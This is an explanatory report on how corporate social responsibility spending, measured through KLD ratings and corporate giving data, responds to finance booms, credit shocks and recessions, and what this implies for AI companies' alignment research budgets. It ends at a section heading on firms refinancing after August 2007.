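# How corporate social responsibility spending responds to downturns and competition, and what that implies for AI companies' alignment budgets

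## What responsibility spending is and why it might rise or fall

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for its employees, customers, local communities or the environment beyond what the law and immediate profit require. Responsibility spending is the money, staff and equipment it puts into this. Examples include a scholarship fund and a filter that cleans a factory's exhaust more than regulators require. The sums can be large. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) reports that Intel allocated $100 million to education programmes and energy conservation in 2009, General Electric gave $160 million to community and employee philanthropy in 2007, and Google set out in the mid-2000s to put 1% of its profits into socially responsible projects.

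Economists first debated whether companies should spend this money at all. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's only responsibility was to maximise profit, and that governments should supply public goods. *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility*, a research survey by Kitzmueller and Shimshack (2012), describes how economists later began asking why companies do it. The survey defines CSR as any social or environmental behaviour that goes beyond legal requirements, whatever the motive. A company may expect the spending to raise profits by winning loyal customers or milder regulation. Its shareholders may accept a lower profit to support a cause. Or its managers may be spending shareholders' money on causes of their own. The word "immediate" in the definition above allows for all three motives, since a programme that repays its cost in five years still counts as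 CSR.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. An AI company's alignment budget is the staff, money and compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train, run and study AI models) that it voluntarily assigns to this research. The budget resembles responsibility spending because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the company nothing, and managers can cut it without breaking a law.

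A company's legal form changes this less than one might expect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty does not by itself set an amount to spend on research. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say the company's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come if the public benefit became costly.

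The comparison between CSR and alignment research is weaker in one important respect, because alignment research can also improve the product. Kitzmueller and Shimshack discuss "impure public goods", which a firm produces jointly with something it sells. For example, a less polluting car gives its owner transport and everyone else cleaner air. Research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully is similar, since customers pay for the result. Fewer customers pay for research on how to supervise systems far more capable than those on sale. Evidence about CSR therefore applies most directly to the work that customers do not pay for, while spending on other alignment work may rise and fall more like spending on ordinary product development. A company could also keep its total alignment budget steady while moving researchers from one kind of work to the other.

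Alignment research also differs from philanthropy because it deals with hazards of the company's own product. Intel, for example, did not cause the shortcomings of the schools it helped. Spending on workplace safety or pollution control is closer in this respect, though the law sets minimum standards for much of it.

### Level, share and sensitivity

Whether a budget has "grown" depends on the measure. The level is the amount itself. The share is the amount divided by revenue. The sensitivity compares two rates of change:

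sensitivity = percentage change in spending ÷ percentage change in revenue (or profit)

Suppose a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion while its alignment budget rises from $100 million to $150 million. The level of spending has risen by 50%, but its share of revenue has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. Because revenue grew by 200%, the sensitivity is 0.25. The company can truthfully announce its largest alignment budget ever, and a critic would also be right that it has halved the share.

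Spending is procyclical if it rises in good economic times and falls in bad ones, which means a sensitivity above zero. At a sensitivity of exactly 1 the share stays constant. Google's plan to spend 1% of profits had that property by construction: had profits halved, the formula would have halved the money too. A pledge of a fixed share can look like a safeguard, but it ties the level to the company's fortunes. If the company in the example now loses a fifth of its revenue, dropping from $30 billion to $24 billion, the $150 million budget could go several ways:

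| Sensitivity | New budget | New share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 million | 0.63% |
| 0.25 | $142.5 million | 0.59% |
| 1 | $120 million | 0.50% |
| 2 | $90 million | 0.38% |

With a sensitivity of 0.25, the share rises during the downturn even though the company is cutting its responsibility spending, so anyone who watched only the share would mistake the cut for a stronger commitment.

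In real accounts, the amount spent and its share of revenue can diverge even more sharply. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose nearly fourfold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But they fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, because revenue grew from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. The implied sensitivity of these costs to revenue is about 0.22. The figures cover the company's computing in general, so they don't measure its spending on alignment research.

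The level of spending matters most for how much research gets done. The share is a rough guide to priority, and it is also useful if the problem grows with the business, because a company that sells more capable models to many more customers may need more alignment work just to keep up. Profit is often a poor base for measuring how sensitive spending is at AI companies. The Indian Express puts Anthropic's operating loss at $693 million in the first half of 2026, against $2.14 billion a year earlier, and a percentage change between two losses can't be used to calculate a meaningful sensitivity. Loss-making companies also depend partly on investors' money, so a downturn may first affect them through a failed funding round, well before sales fall.

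### Three predictions

A company short of cash cuts the projects that will earn it the least in the near term. Such a company is under a financial constraint, meaning it can't raise enough cash to fund everything it otherwise would. *Strategic management during the financial crisis* (Flammer and Ioannou, 2021) explains the logic with the standard rule of corporate budgeting, which is that a firm takes on a project if the expected rate of return exceeds the cost of the money. A firm with projects returning 15%, 10% and 7% that can borrow at 6% funds all three. If lenders raise their rate to 9%, it drops the 7% project and keeps the others. The rule applies to CSR as it does to any other spending, so a staff programme that saves the firm a lot of money on recruitment would survive while a marginal new warehouse would be cut. Timing also matters, because a return that arrives in ten years does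 little for a firm with wages to pay this month.

Hong and colleagues argue that a firm's finances limit its responsibility spending even when managers spend for moral reasons. In their model, firms divide limited cash between equipment and good works, and less constrained firms spend more on good works. By the same reasoning, the alignment research with the most distant or least certain payoff would probably be the most likely to be cut when cash is short, even at a company whose leaders believe in it.

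Competition could push CSR spending in either direction. Rivals force prices down, which removes the profits that paid for CSR, but a firm that cannot win on price may use CSR to stand out. Kitzmueller and Shimshack describe a market in which some firms spend on CSR and charge more to customers who care about it, while others skip it and sell for less to customers who do not. This requires customers to know which firm is which, and enough of them to be willing to pay more. An AI company that sells to banks worried about unreliable software might find such customers, though one that competes mainly on price and speed might not. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between firms that sell to the public and firms that sell to other businesses.

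Reputation is the main reason to expect spending to hold up when cash is short. A firm with a reputational motive spends so that customers, staff, investors or officials will think better of it, and in some accounts the resulting goodwill is a kind of insurance against bad times. In their survey, Kitzmueller and Shimshack found consistent evidence that consumer markets and political pressure, from activists as well as governments, drive CSR, but only limited systematic evidence that labour markets or shareholder preferences do. This gives little support to the common hope that idealistic employees will hold a company to its promises, although the survey predates the AI companies, where a small number of researchers may have unusual bargaining power.

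Concern for reputation gives a company a reason to protect only the spending that outsiders can see. Cutting an advertised programme brings bad publicity, but quietly leaving vacancies unfilled in an internal team may not. This motive should therefore affect the mix of spending as much as the total, with published reports and named programmes lasting longer than staff time and equipment that outsiders cannot count. At an AI company, outsiders can see a public safety report but usually not the number of chips assigned to alignment experiments.

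The audiences may also want different things, so delaying a risky model can impress one and alarm another. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its reputation on putting safety before commercial dominance and began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company might now cloud safety decisions, such as a delay, that could hurt the share price.

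These forces can act on the same company at once, so steady total spending is hard to interpret. A firm may have kept its programmes because they were profitable or because cutting them would have looked bad. Comparing visible programmes with hidden ones of similar profitability would help tell these explanations apart, but researchers can rarely observe the hidden ones.

### What the ratings measure

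Most studies in this field do not observe spending because, as Flammer and Ioannou point out, companies do not report CSR as a separate expense. Companies include it in broad accounting items such as "selling, general and administrative expenses", along with advertising and office rent. Researchers therefore use ratings, mainly those of Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), an investment research firm that scored large US companies every year. KLD drew on questionnaires to companies, financial statements, press releases, government surveys and academic publications.

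A KLD rating is a list of yes-or-no marks. In the example Hong and colleagues give, the community category has four possible strengths, including charitable giving and support for housing, and four possible concerns, including tax disputes. A company gets one point for each strength and one for each concern, so a company that does well on "charitable giving" and "innovative giving" but has a tax dispute has a strengths score of 2 and a concerns score of 1. Researchers add up the points across categories such as employee relations, environment and product quality. In Hong and colleagues' sample of S&P 500 companies (an index of large US firms) from 1991 to 2008, the average was about 2 strengths and 1.6 concerns, so gaining or losing a single mark is a large change for a typical firm.

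The main flaw in this design is that the ratings count programmes, not dollars. A company could cut its charitable giving from $20 million to $12 million and keep the same score, as long as it still met the criterion. Another could gain a point by starting a cheap scheme that happens to qualify. A fall in scores after a shock is therefore more informative than no change, because it probably means that firms dropped or weakened something substantial. Steady scores may mean that firms protected their spending, or that they trimmed every programme while closing none. The ratings also rest largely on public or company-supplied information, which a firm with a reputational motive would take care to preserve.

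Researchers disagree about how to combine the marks. Hong and colleagues subtract concerns from strengths. Flammer and Ioannou count only strengths in their main analysis because, they argue, strengths and concerns are not opposite ends of one quality. They report similar results with the net score. The choice affects what a change in the score means, because a net score can improve when a tax dispute ends, even if the company spends nothing more.

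The marks also may not fully track real conduct. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, checked KLD's environmental marks for 588 US companies against records of toxic emissions and regulatory penalties. Concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and firms with more of them went on to have slightly more pollution and violations. Strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. This is a problem for studying spending, because strengths are the part of the rating closest to what a company chooses to fund. The weakness may not extend to every category. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings*, a study in *Business & Society*, found that the ratings measured past performance and predicted future performance in workforce diversity and corporate governance.

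### Separating a shock from everything else

Even perfect spending data would not show why a company changed its spending. A company that cuts its programmes in a recession may have done so because its lenders became stricter, its customers stopped buying, or a new chief executive disliked the programmes. Difference-in-differences is the standard way to isolate one of these causes. It compares the change in spending at firms that a shock affected with the change at similar firms that it did not affect.

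Flammer and Ioannou illustrate the idea with two firms that each took out a ten-year loan in mid-1997. Firm A had to replace its loan in July 2007 and firm B in August. Between those months, a panic in the credit markets sharply raised borrowing costs. Whether a firm had borrowed in July or August 1997 was close to chance, so firm B's higher borrowing costs are weak evidence about how well it was managed.

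Now give the firms some invented KLD scores. Firm A goes from 5 strengths before the panic to 4 afterwards, and firm B from 7 to 5. Looking at B alone, one would blame dear credit for the loss of two points. But A lost a point without having to refinance at the higher rate, perhaps because the recession hurt its sales. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

(5 − 7) − (4 − 5) = −2 − (−1) = −1

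Expensive credit accounts for one lost point. The calculation removes the effect of B's higher starting score and of anything that hits both firms alike. It assumes that B would have lost one point, as A did, if it had also refinanced in July, which no one can check directly. That would be a guess with only two firms, but with hundreds in each group, events that affect only one firm tend to average out, and researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together in earlier years.

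Because this method cancels out changes common to both firms, it can't show how much a downturn reduces CSR overall. In the example, the recession took a point from both firms, and the estimate leaves that point out. An estimate of zero would mean that more expensive credit made no extra difference to the firms it hit, but every firm in the country could still have cut its programmes by the same amount.

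## The dot-com boom, 1996–2000: cheaper finance and responsibility ratings

If a shortage of cash holds responsibility spending down, cheaper finance should raise it, most of all at the firms that were shortest of cash. Between 1996 and 2000, investors paid very high prices for shares, so a company that couldn't easily borrow could raise money by selling new ones. Hong and colleagues used this boom to test the idea, comparing the KLD responsibility ratings of firms that had been financially constrained with those of firms that had not. Their model of a firm dividing limited cash also predicts when the firm will stop responsibility spending altogether.

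### Dividing limited cash

A firm in the model has an amount of cash, Γ (the Greek letter gamma). It spends K on capital, such as machines and buildings, and G on good works, and it can't spend more than it has:

K + G ≤ Γ

Capital produces output for sale, and each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Profit is output minus spending on capital and good works. The manager values both profit and good works, and splits the spending to get the combination they value most.

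When a firm has plenty of cash, the limit on its spending has no effect. It buys capital until the last dollar spent returns exactly a dollar, and does as much good as the manager wants. With less cash, it reduces both kinds of spending. If its cash is below a cut-off, which Hong and colleagues call Γ*, it spends nothing on good works and puts every dollar into capital.

The cut-off depends on the assumption that the first dollar of good works has only limited value to the manager, while the first dollar of equipment is enormously valuable because a firm with no equipment produces nothing. The manager starts spending on good works once another dollar of equipment is worth no more than the first dollar of good works. This happens before the firm has all the equipment it would ideally buy, so a firm that does good works may still be short of money. The assumption doesn't fit every kind of responsibility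 spending. If customers refused to buy an AI model that had gone through no safety work, the first dollar of that work would be as valuable as the first dollar spent on servers, and the company would not cut safety spending to zero.

The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how the split changes. Suppose capital K produces output of 20√K, and good works G give the manager a benefit of 2G − G²/40, in the same units as profit. Another dollar of capital then adds 10/√K to output, and another dollar of good works adds 2 − G/20 to the benefit. The manager shifts money between the two until these amounts are equal. If cash is plentiful, the manager keeps spending until both equal 1, the cost of the extra dollar.

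| Cash (Γ) | Capital (K) | Good works (G) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 79.5 |
| 30 | 27.9 | 2.1 | 75.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 64 |

The cut-off is 25, because at that point another dollar of capital adds 10/√25 = 2 to output, which equals the value of the first dollar of good works. Halving the firm's cash from 120 to 60 reduces good works by 43% and capital by 51%. Halving it again, to 30, reduces good works by 81% and capital by 43%. The percentages depend on the invented formulas, but any firm that gets close enough to its cut-off will cut good works by a larger percentage than capital.

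Good works earn nothing in this example. The firm with 60 would have made a profit of 94.9 instead of 79.5 if it had put everything into capital. Yet the firms in the table that do more good also earn more, because they have more cash to spend on both capital and good works. A researcher who saw only the columns for good works and profit might conclude that responsibility is profitable. Hong and colleagues argue that much of the research on "doing well by doing good" has this flaw.

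The model does not specify the manager's motive for good works, and its proof that more cash leads to more of them requires only fairly mild conditions. One condition is that higher profit reduces the appeal of good works, if at all, by less than it reduces the appeal of further profit. The result may fail if a firm does good works to impress lenders, because good works are then worth more to the firm when it needs a loan, and a shortage of cash could increase them.

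### The ratings before, during and after the boom

The test uses the net KLD scores of S&P 500 firms from 1991 to 2008. Researchers can't observe a financial constraint directly, so Hong and colleagues used three substitutes:

- the Kaplan–Zingales (KZ) index, which rises with a firm's debt and its market valuation, and falls with its cash flow, cash holdings and dividends;
- whether the firm had gone a year without buying back any of its own shares, since a firm that hands cash to shareholders is probably not short of it;
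- the average credit rating of its bonds.

Constrained firms had lower responsibility scores by all three measures of constraint. Among firms in the same year and broad industry, a firm that was less constrained by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) scored 0.16 points higher when constraint was measured by the KZ index and 0.45 points higher when it was measured by bond ratings. Firms with no buybacks scored 0.23 points lower than the rest. These differences are modest. A gap of 0.45 points would arise if nearly half the firms in one group had one extra mark.

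A badly run firm might be both short of cash and careless about its neighbours, so these gaps don't prove that lack of money lowers ratings. To test the effect of the boom, Hong and colleagues sorted firms by their financial condition in 1991 and 1992 and kept them in those groups throughout. They left out technology firms, because the boom could have changed their conduct for reasons other than cheaper finance. They measured how much the ratings gap between constrained and unconstrained firms changed in 1996–2000, compared with the years before and after.

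| Measure of constraint | Usual effect on net score | Change during the boom |
|---|---|---|
| KZ index, per point | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| No share buybacks | −0.23 | +0.29 |
| Bond rating, per grade worse | −0.16 | +0.10 |

Financially constrained firms usually have lower responsibility ratings. The boom eliminated this gap when constraint is measured by the KZ index or buybacks, and reduced it by about two-thirds when constraint is measured by bond ratings. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from somewhat different samples, but chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three changes.

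The years after the boom are more relevant to whether companies cut spending in bad times, but the evidence for them is weaker. Hong and colleagues also compared the boom with 2001–2008 alone. Constrained firms' ratings fell relative to other firms' by about as much as they had risen: 0.17 points per unit of the KZ index, 0.25 for firms without buybacks and 0.09 per bond grade. But the margins of error were wide, and none of these three estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper therefore gives firmer evidence that cheap money raised ratings than that its disappearance lowered them. The second effect need not match the first, and Flammer and Ioannou found no average fall in the ratings of firms hit by the 2007–2009 credit crunch.

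The average net score across all firms also followed the boom. It peaked in the late 1990s, then declined, and was below zero in 2007 and 2008. Average strengths rose over the whole period, but concerns rose faster, so the fall in the net score is poor evidence that the typical firm closed programmes.

### Whether money was the cause

Constrained firms' gain during the boom was similar in size whether measured against the years before 1996 or the years after 2000, which is evidence against a steady improvement unrelated to the boom. Under such a trend, the firms would have scored higher during the boom than before it, but lower than after it. Firms dropping out of the sample could also have distorted the result. If cash-poor firms with generous programmes tended to fail after 2000, the average for constrained firms would have fallen even if no surviving firm had changed, but this can't explain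 the rise before 2000.

These checks don't rule out causes that came and went with the boom. Heavily indebted firms gain a lot when their sales grow, so they may have paid for their programmes from higher sales rather than by issuing shares. A shortage of workers could also have pushed these firms to treat their staff better. In either case, responsibility spending would still be procyclical, but for reasons that have little to do with access to finance.

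Hong and colleagues' second test partly deals with this by following each firm's own share price. A firm's score tended to rise when its market value rose relative to its accounting value. This happened only in the half of firms that were more constrained on the KZ index. The response was also stronger in firms with low-grade bonds. Firms without buybacks showed a stronger response too, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The test cancels out anything that affected all firms in a given year, so a general boom can't explain the result. But a high share price can also reflect good prospects, and a firm with good prospects might start new programmes even if finance had not become cheaper.

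Firms' other spending fits the finance explanation less well. In the model, firms with extra cash spend more on capital as well as good works, and in the invented example most of the extra money goes into capital. Yet during the boom the constrained firms' capital spending barely changed relative to other firms'. The largest estimate was a rise of about 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Research and development (R&D) spending rose more, by $48.8 million at firms without buybacks, or 14% of the average, but that estimate has a standard error of $34 million. Hong and colleagues conclude that good works respond to spare money much more than capital or R&D do, probably because firms don't regard good works as part of their core business.

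That conclusion is plausible, but it compares rating points with dollars. Dividing each change by the typical spread between firms puts them on a common scale. For firms without buybacks, the boom raised ratings by 0.12 standard deviations, R&D by 0.08 and capital spending by 0.04. This is the order Hong and colleagues describe, but the gap between ratings and R&D is not large given the uncertainty. Less favourably, the flat capital spending could also mean that finance for these very large firms never eased much and something else raised their scores.

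The boom's effect on ratings also can't be converted into dollars with any confidence. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, compared KLD scores with the charitable donations of about 100 large US firms between 2000 and 2011. One more net point was associated with roughly 7% more giving. At that rate, the 0.45-point gap on bond ratings would amount to about 3% of donations, or around $1 million a year for the median firm, which gave $30–40 million. But changes in a firm's score from one year to the next had no statistically reliable link to changes in its giving, and the boom test relies entirely on changes in scores. Donations are only a small part of responsibility spending, so the ratings may still reflect changes in other parts of it.

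### State laws that made lending safer

A change in US bankruptcy law provides evidence that does not depend on the boom. When an American company goes bankrupt, a court freeze stops its lenders from seizing the assets it pledged to them. Companies avoided this by selling assets to a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, which borrowed against them and stayed solvent if the company failed. Gong and Wang (2023) explain in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* that a judge could still decide the sale was really a loan and apply the freeze. Between 1997 and 2005, seven states passed laws that made it harder for judges to do this. Lenders became more confident of recovering their money, so the companies covered by the laws could borrow more easily.

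Attig (2023), in *Relaxed Financial Constraints and Corporate Social Responsibility*, used these laws in a difference-in-differences study. CSR rose at covered firms relative to others, and it rose more at firms that had been financially constrained or had volatile cash flows. Firms that borrowed more afterwards were also among those that responded most. Attig treats the laws as effective from 1997 to 2003, when a federal court overrode the Texas law and cast doubt on the rest. That period overlaps with the dot-com boom, but the boom affected firms with and without the new protection. The comparison therefore removes much of the boom's effect, which makes the study better evidence of how finance affects CSR than the boom itself is.

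Product ratings moved the other way, falling after borrowing became easier. Attig suggests, only as a possible explanation, that financially constrained firms had been giving priority to product quality and innovation, and gave them less attention once money was available for other things. If so, firms short of cash protect the responsible conduct that also helps sell their products and cut back on the rest. An AI company in that position would protect the alignment research that customers pay for.

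Gong and Wang tested the effect of the same laws on measured pollution, which avoids the weakness of the ratings. They followed individual plants from 1993 to 2015 and found that toxic emissions fell by about 21% on average at plants whose parent companies the laws covered. The decline began in the third year, which is about how long a firm might take to borrow money and to buy and install equipment. Production growth did not change significantly, and the firms spent more on pollution control and obtained more patents on green technology. Some of the improvement was better compliance with environmental regulations, so not all of it counts as CSR. Still, the result shows that access to finance can change how much a firm pollutes, as well as the programmes that a rating agency counts.

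A tax break in 2004 produced contrary evidence. The American Jobs Creation Act temporarily cut the tax on profits that US companies brought home from foreign subsidiaries from 35% to 5.25%. Rusinova and Wernicke (2016), in *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied 908 firms, 253 of which used the break. Among those 253, the least financially constrained firms gained about one net KLD point, while the most constrained firms' strengths score fell by about three-quarters of a point. The constraint model predicts nearly the reverse, because firms short of cash should respond most to getting more of it and firms with plenty should not respond.

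Rusinova and Wernicke's explanation is that constrained firms had been using CSR to show investors and lenders that they were well run and low-risk, and no longer needed to when cheap cash arrived from abroad. The model can't account for this motive, which may apply to AI companies, since a lab that depends on outside investors could fund visible safety work partly to reassure them. However, the study is less persuasive than the work on creditor rights. Companies chose whether to bring money home, and Rusinova and Wernicke had to correct for that choice statistically. The effects are also surprisingly large, given that the average S&P 500 firm had only about two strengths. Attig's results and the boom suggest instead that easier finance raises CSR at constrained firms, and the balance of evidence favours that view, though less strongly than the boom study alone might suggest.

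### Spending other people's money

Apple's ratings show how hard it can be to tell whether a company cut CSR because it was short of cash or because its leadership's views changed. Cheng and colleagues report that Apple had a net KLD score of between 4 and 6 in 1991–1994, when the average S&P 500 firm scored below 1. In 1996, with the company approaching bankruptcy, its score fell to 1. They link the fall to Steve Jobs, who cut all of Apple's CSR programmes because he thought a company's responsibility was to make great products. But Jobs did not become interim chief executive until 1997, so the cash crisis is the likelier cause of the initial fall. His views may help explain why the score stayed low for most of the following years, when Apple was no longer short of money.

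Cheng and colleagues asked whether managers spend more on CSR than shareholders would choose. A manager who owns a tiny share of a company bears almost none of the cost of a CSR programme but enjoys all the personal satisfaction or prestige. Economists call this an agency problem, because the manager is supposed to act as the owners' agent. If this problem drives CSR, spending should fall when managers have a larger stake in profits or when shareholders supervise them more closely.

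Their first test used a 2003 tax cut that lowered the top US tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. A typical manager in their sample owned 0.3% of the company. If the company paid out $10 million as dividends instead of spending it on a programme that earned nothing, that manager would receive $30,000 before tax, which is $19,500 after tax at the old rate and $25,500 at the new one. The tax cut therefore raised the programme's personal cost to the manager. Managers with almost no shares would hardly notice the change, and those with large holdings would already have had a reason to avoid wasteful programmes, so the largest spending cuts should come from managers in between.

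The ratings of 503 large firms fit this pattern. By the end of 2004, the ratings of firms with medium management ownership had fallen 0.32 points more than those of firms with low ownership and 0.49 points more than those of firms with high ownership. The gap with low-ownership firms was only weakly significant and had shrunk by 2006. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with false dates for the tax cut, they found no such pattern. The unusual shape of the response also makes it harder to explain in other ways. A difference of $6,000 on a $10 million programme still seems too small to sway a wealthy executive. But companies also raised their dividends much more often after the tax cut, which suggests that some executives did respond to it.

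The second test compared companies where shareholder proposals for tighter control of management narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Whether a close vote passes is largely luck. The annual change in the net KLD score was about 0.6 points lower where the proposal passed. But only 157 of the 3,853 votes were within one percentage point of 50%. Most of the close votes took place in 2008–2011, when shareholders were unusually combative after the financial crisis, so the size of the effect may be different in calmer years.

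Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023) later published the tax-cut analysis in a journal, adding the finding that the market value of the medium-ownership firms rose relative to others. They acknowledged that the wider evidence on managers' motives was mixed, but work on actual donations supports their view. Masulis and Reza (2023), in *Private benefits of corporate philanthropy and distortions to corporate financing and investment*, found that corporate giving acts as a private benefit for managers and discourages them from seeking outside finance, especially debt. This suggests that some firms have both low debt and high ratings because their managers like to give. That would help explain the usual gap in ratings between indebted and debt-free firms, but not why the gap closed during the boom, since a lasting taste for giving would raise a firm's ratings every year.

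Cheng and colleagues' results apply to the last dollar a firm spends on CSR. Earlier dollars may well be profitable, and the results don't suggest that shareholders would want to cut them. If AI companies behave similarly, closer shareholder control would put pressure on the alignment projects with the weakest commercial case, possibly even when the company had plenty of cash.

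## The 2007–2009 financial crisis: which programmes firms kept and which they cut

The end of the dot-com boom left it unclear whether companies cut responsibility spending when they are short of money. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 is a harder test because credit became expensive just as sales fell sharply. US output shrank by about 5% between December 2007 and June 2009, and 8.7 million people lost their jobs. Most large companies reduced their donations, but firms that had to borrow at crisis rates kept about the same responsibility ratings as firms that did not have to.

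### Donations in 2008–2009 and 2020

Charitable donations are the easiest part of responsibility spending to count in dollars. Giving USA, a yearly estimate of all US donations, put corporate giving at $15.7 billion in 2007. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Corporate Giving Will Fare in This Recession*, just 197 companies that responded to one survey gave $11 billion, or roughly 70% of the total.

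Because giving is so concentrated, the total can rise while most companies are cutting, as happened in 2009. The Committee Encouraging Corporate Philanthropy (CECP), which surveys large donors, had figures from 95 companies for both 2008 and 2009. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nearly 60% of Big Companies Cut Their Giving in 2009, Report Says* (2010) reports that 59% of these companies gave less than the year before, and 40% cut their giving by at least a tenth. Yet the group's combined giving rose to $9.93 billion because some of the others gave so much more. Giving USA also found an increase, of 5.9%, which brought corporate giving to within 1% of its level before the recession, according to CSRwire's *In a Turbulent Year, a Majority of Companies Reduce Giving*. These two figures imply an earlier drop of about 6%.

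Product donations also made 2009 look better than it was for charities that needed cash. Cash giving fell 7.5% among the large companies in a survey reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *America's Biggest Businesses Set Flat Giving Budgets* (2010). Wal-Mart, the largest cash donor, gave 10.1% less and AT&T gave 12.6% less, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2010), and donated goods and services offset only part of the decline. The drug company Pfizer alone gave $2.35 billion in cash and products that year. A donated product may cost a company much less than its stated value, so totals that include products are a poor guide to how much money companies gave up.

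The typical donor's figures are more informative. Branca, Pina and Catalão-Lopes (2012), in *Corporate Giving, Competition and the Economic Cycle*, collected the medians from CECP's surveys:

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median giving | $21.9 million | $23.5 million | $26.0 million | $19.3 million |
| Median share of revenue | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Median share of pre-tax profit | 0.88% | 0.92% | 1.23% | 1.12% |

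Median giving rose by 10% in 2008, perhaps because companies had set their budgets before the worst of the crisis, then fell by 26% in 2009. Giving was a higher share of profit in 2009 than in 2007, even though the median company gave 18% less money, because profits had fallen even further. The companies that answered the survey changed from year to year, so the 26% drop is less reliable than the finding that 59% of a fixed group of 95 companies gave less.

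A company-wide limit on spending was one of the most common reasons companies gave for cutting. Some of the fall was automatic, because many companies match their employees' donations and so gave less in matching gifts after laying off staff. Other companies had multi-year commitments that ended. Profits were rebounding by mid-2010, but 73% of the companies in the Chronicle's survey expected to give about the same that year as in 2009.

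Companies had been more optimistic when the crisis began. In autumn 2008, BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, polled companies at its conference, and 70% said they would maintain or increase their CSR budgets. Its chief executive defended that figure the following June in *Sustainability Stays in the Picture* (Cramer, 2009). He complained that journalists were treating philanthropy and sustainability as the same thing, and argued that a shift from donations to responsible business practices would be good news. He was right that falling donations don't prove that all CSR fell. But companies that attend a sustainability conference are probably more committed than most, and the poll recorded their plans when few of them knew how bad 2009 would be.

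Total corporate giving fell more clearly in the 2020 recession, by 6.1%, or 7.3% after inflation, according to Candid's *Charitable giving grew 5.1 percent in 2020, ‘Giving USA’ finds* (2021), while giving by individuals rose by 2.2% and giving by foundations by 17%. Blackbaud Institute's *Corporate Giving* puts the fall in pre-tax profits that year at 3.5%, which implies that corporate giving fell by about 1.7% for each 1% fall in profits. In 2021, Philanthropy Network reports, profits rose by 37.4% and corporate giving by 23.8%, or about 0.6% for each 1% rise in profits.

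Giving fell faster than profits in 2020 and rose more slowly in 2021, so the share of profit that companies gave away shrank in both years. Two years are too few to establish a rule, but the share has been shrinking for much longer, from a peak of 2% in 1986 to 0.7% in 2021, according to NonProfit PRO. At the 1986 share, companies would have given about $60 billion in 2021 instead of $21 billion. This slow decline has reduced giving far more than either recession did.

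Some companies give more when they are in trouble. Goldman Sachs increased its cash donations by 353% in a year when its pre-tax profits fell by 35%, which implies a sensitivity of giving to profits of about −10. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Corporate Giving Slow to Recover as Economy Remains Shaky* reports that critics suspected the bank of trying to soften the attacks it faced in Congress over the banking crisis. If they were right, a strong enough reputational motive can outweigh a fall in profits. But the bank was under unusual public scrutiny and could still afford to give.

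### Why giving might follow revenue

Branca and her colleagues offer an explanation for procyclical giving that doesn't depend on a shortage of cash, unlike the constraint model of Hong and colleagues. In their model, a company gives to charity purely to attract customers. It sells a quantity q at price p, each unit costs c to make, and it donates an amount S:

profit = (p − c) × q − S

The company keeps increasing its donations until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of extra profit on sales. For a company without competitors, this leads to a simple rule:

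S ÷ revenue = η ÷ ε

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which sales rise when donations rise by 1%, and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Economists have used the same formula for advertising since the 1950s. Donations are worth more to the company when customers respond strongly to them, and less when customers are very sensitive to price, because the company then earns a thin margin on each extra sale.

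Suppose η is 0.0026 and ε is 2, so the company gives away 0.13% of its revenue, the median in CECP's survey for 2008. If a recession reduces its revenue by 20% and customers behave as before, its donations also fall by 20%. If customers also become more careful about prices, and ε rises to 2.6, the share falls to 0.10% and donations drop by 38%. But if hard times also make customers value generous companies more, so that η rises by 30%, the share returns to 0.13%. Branca and colleagues show that giving still moves with revenue when the company has competitors, as long as the way customers and rivals respond doesn't change. The model therefore allows for a company that gives more in a recession. It predicts procyclical giving because it assumes customers' priorities stay about the same.

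The model was tested on US tax records for 1990–2008. The ratio of corporate donations to revenue moved around a stable average, as the model predicts if customers' responses are stable. Giving also rose and fell with the economy. The correlation between its short-term swings and those of output was 0.67, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. Changes in revenue and output helped predict later giving, but changes in profit did not.

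That last result conflicts with the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *Giving USA 2021* (2021), which describes corporate giving as highly responsive to both pre-tax profits and output. The tax records cover only 19 years and stop before the large cuts of 2009, so they can't settle the matter. The difference is important for AI companies because a loss-making company with fast-growing revenue could afford a growing alignment budget if it set the budget as a share of revenue, but would have no budget if it set it as a share of profit.

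### Firms that had to refinance after August 2007

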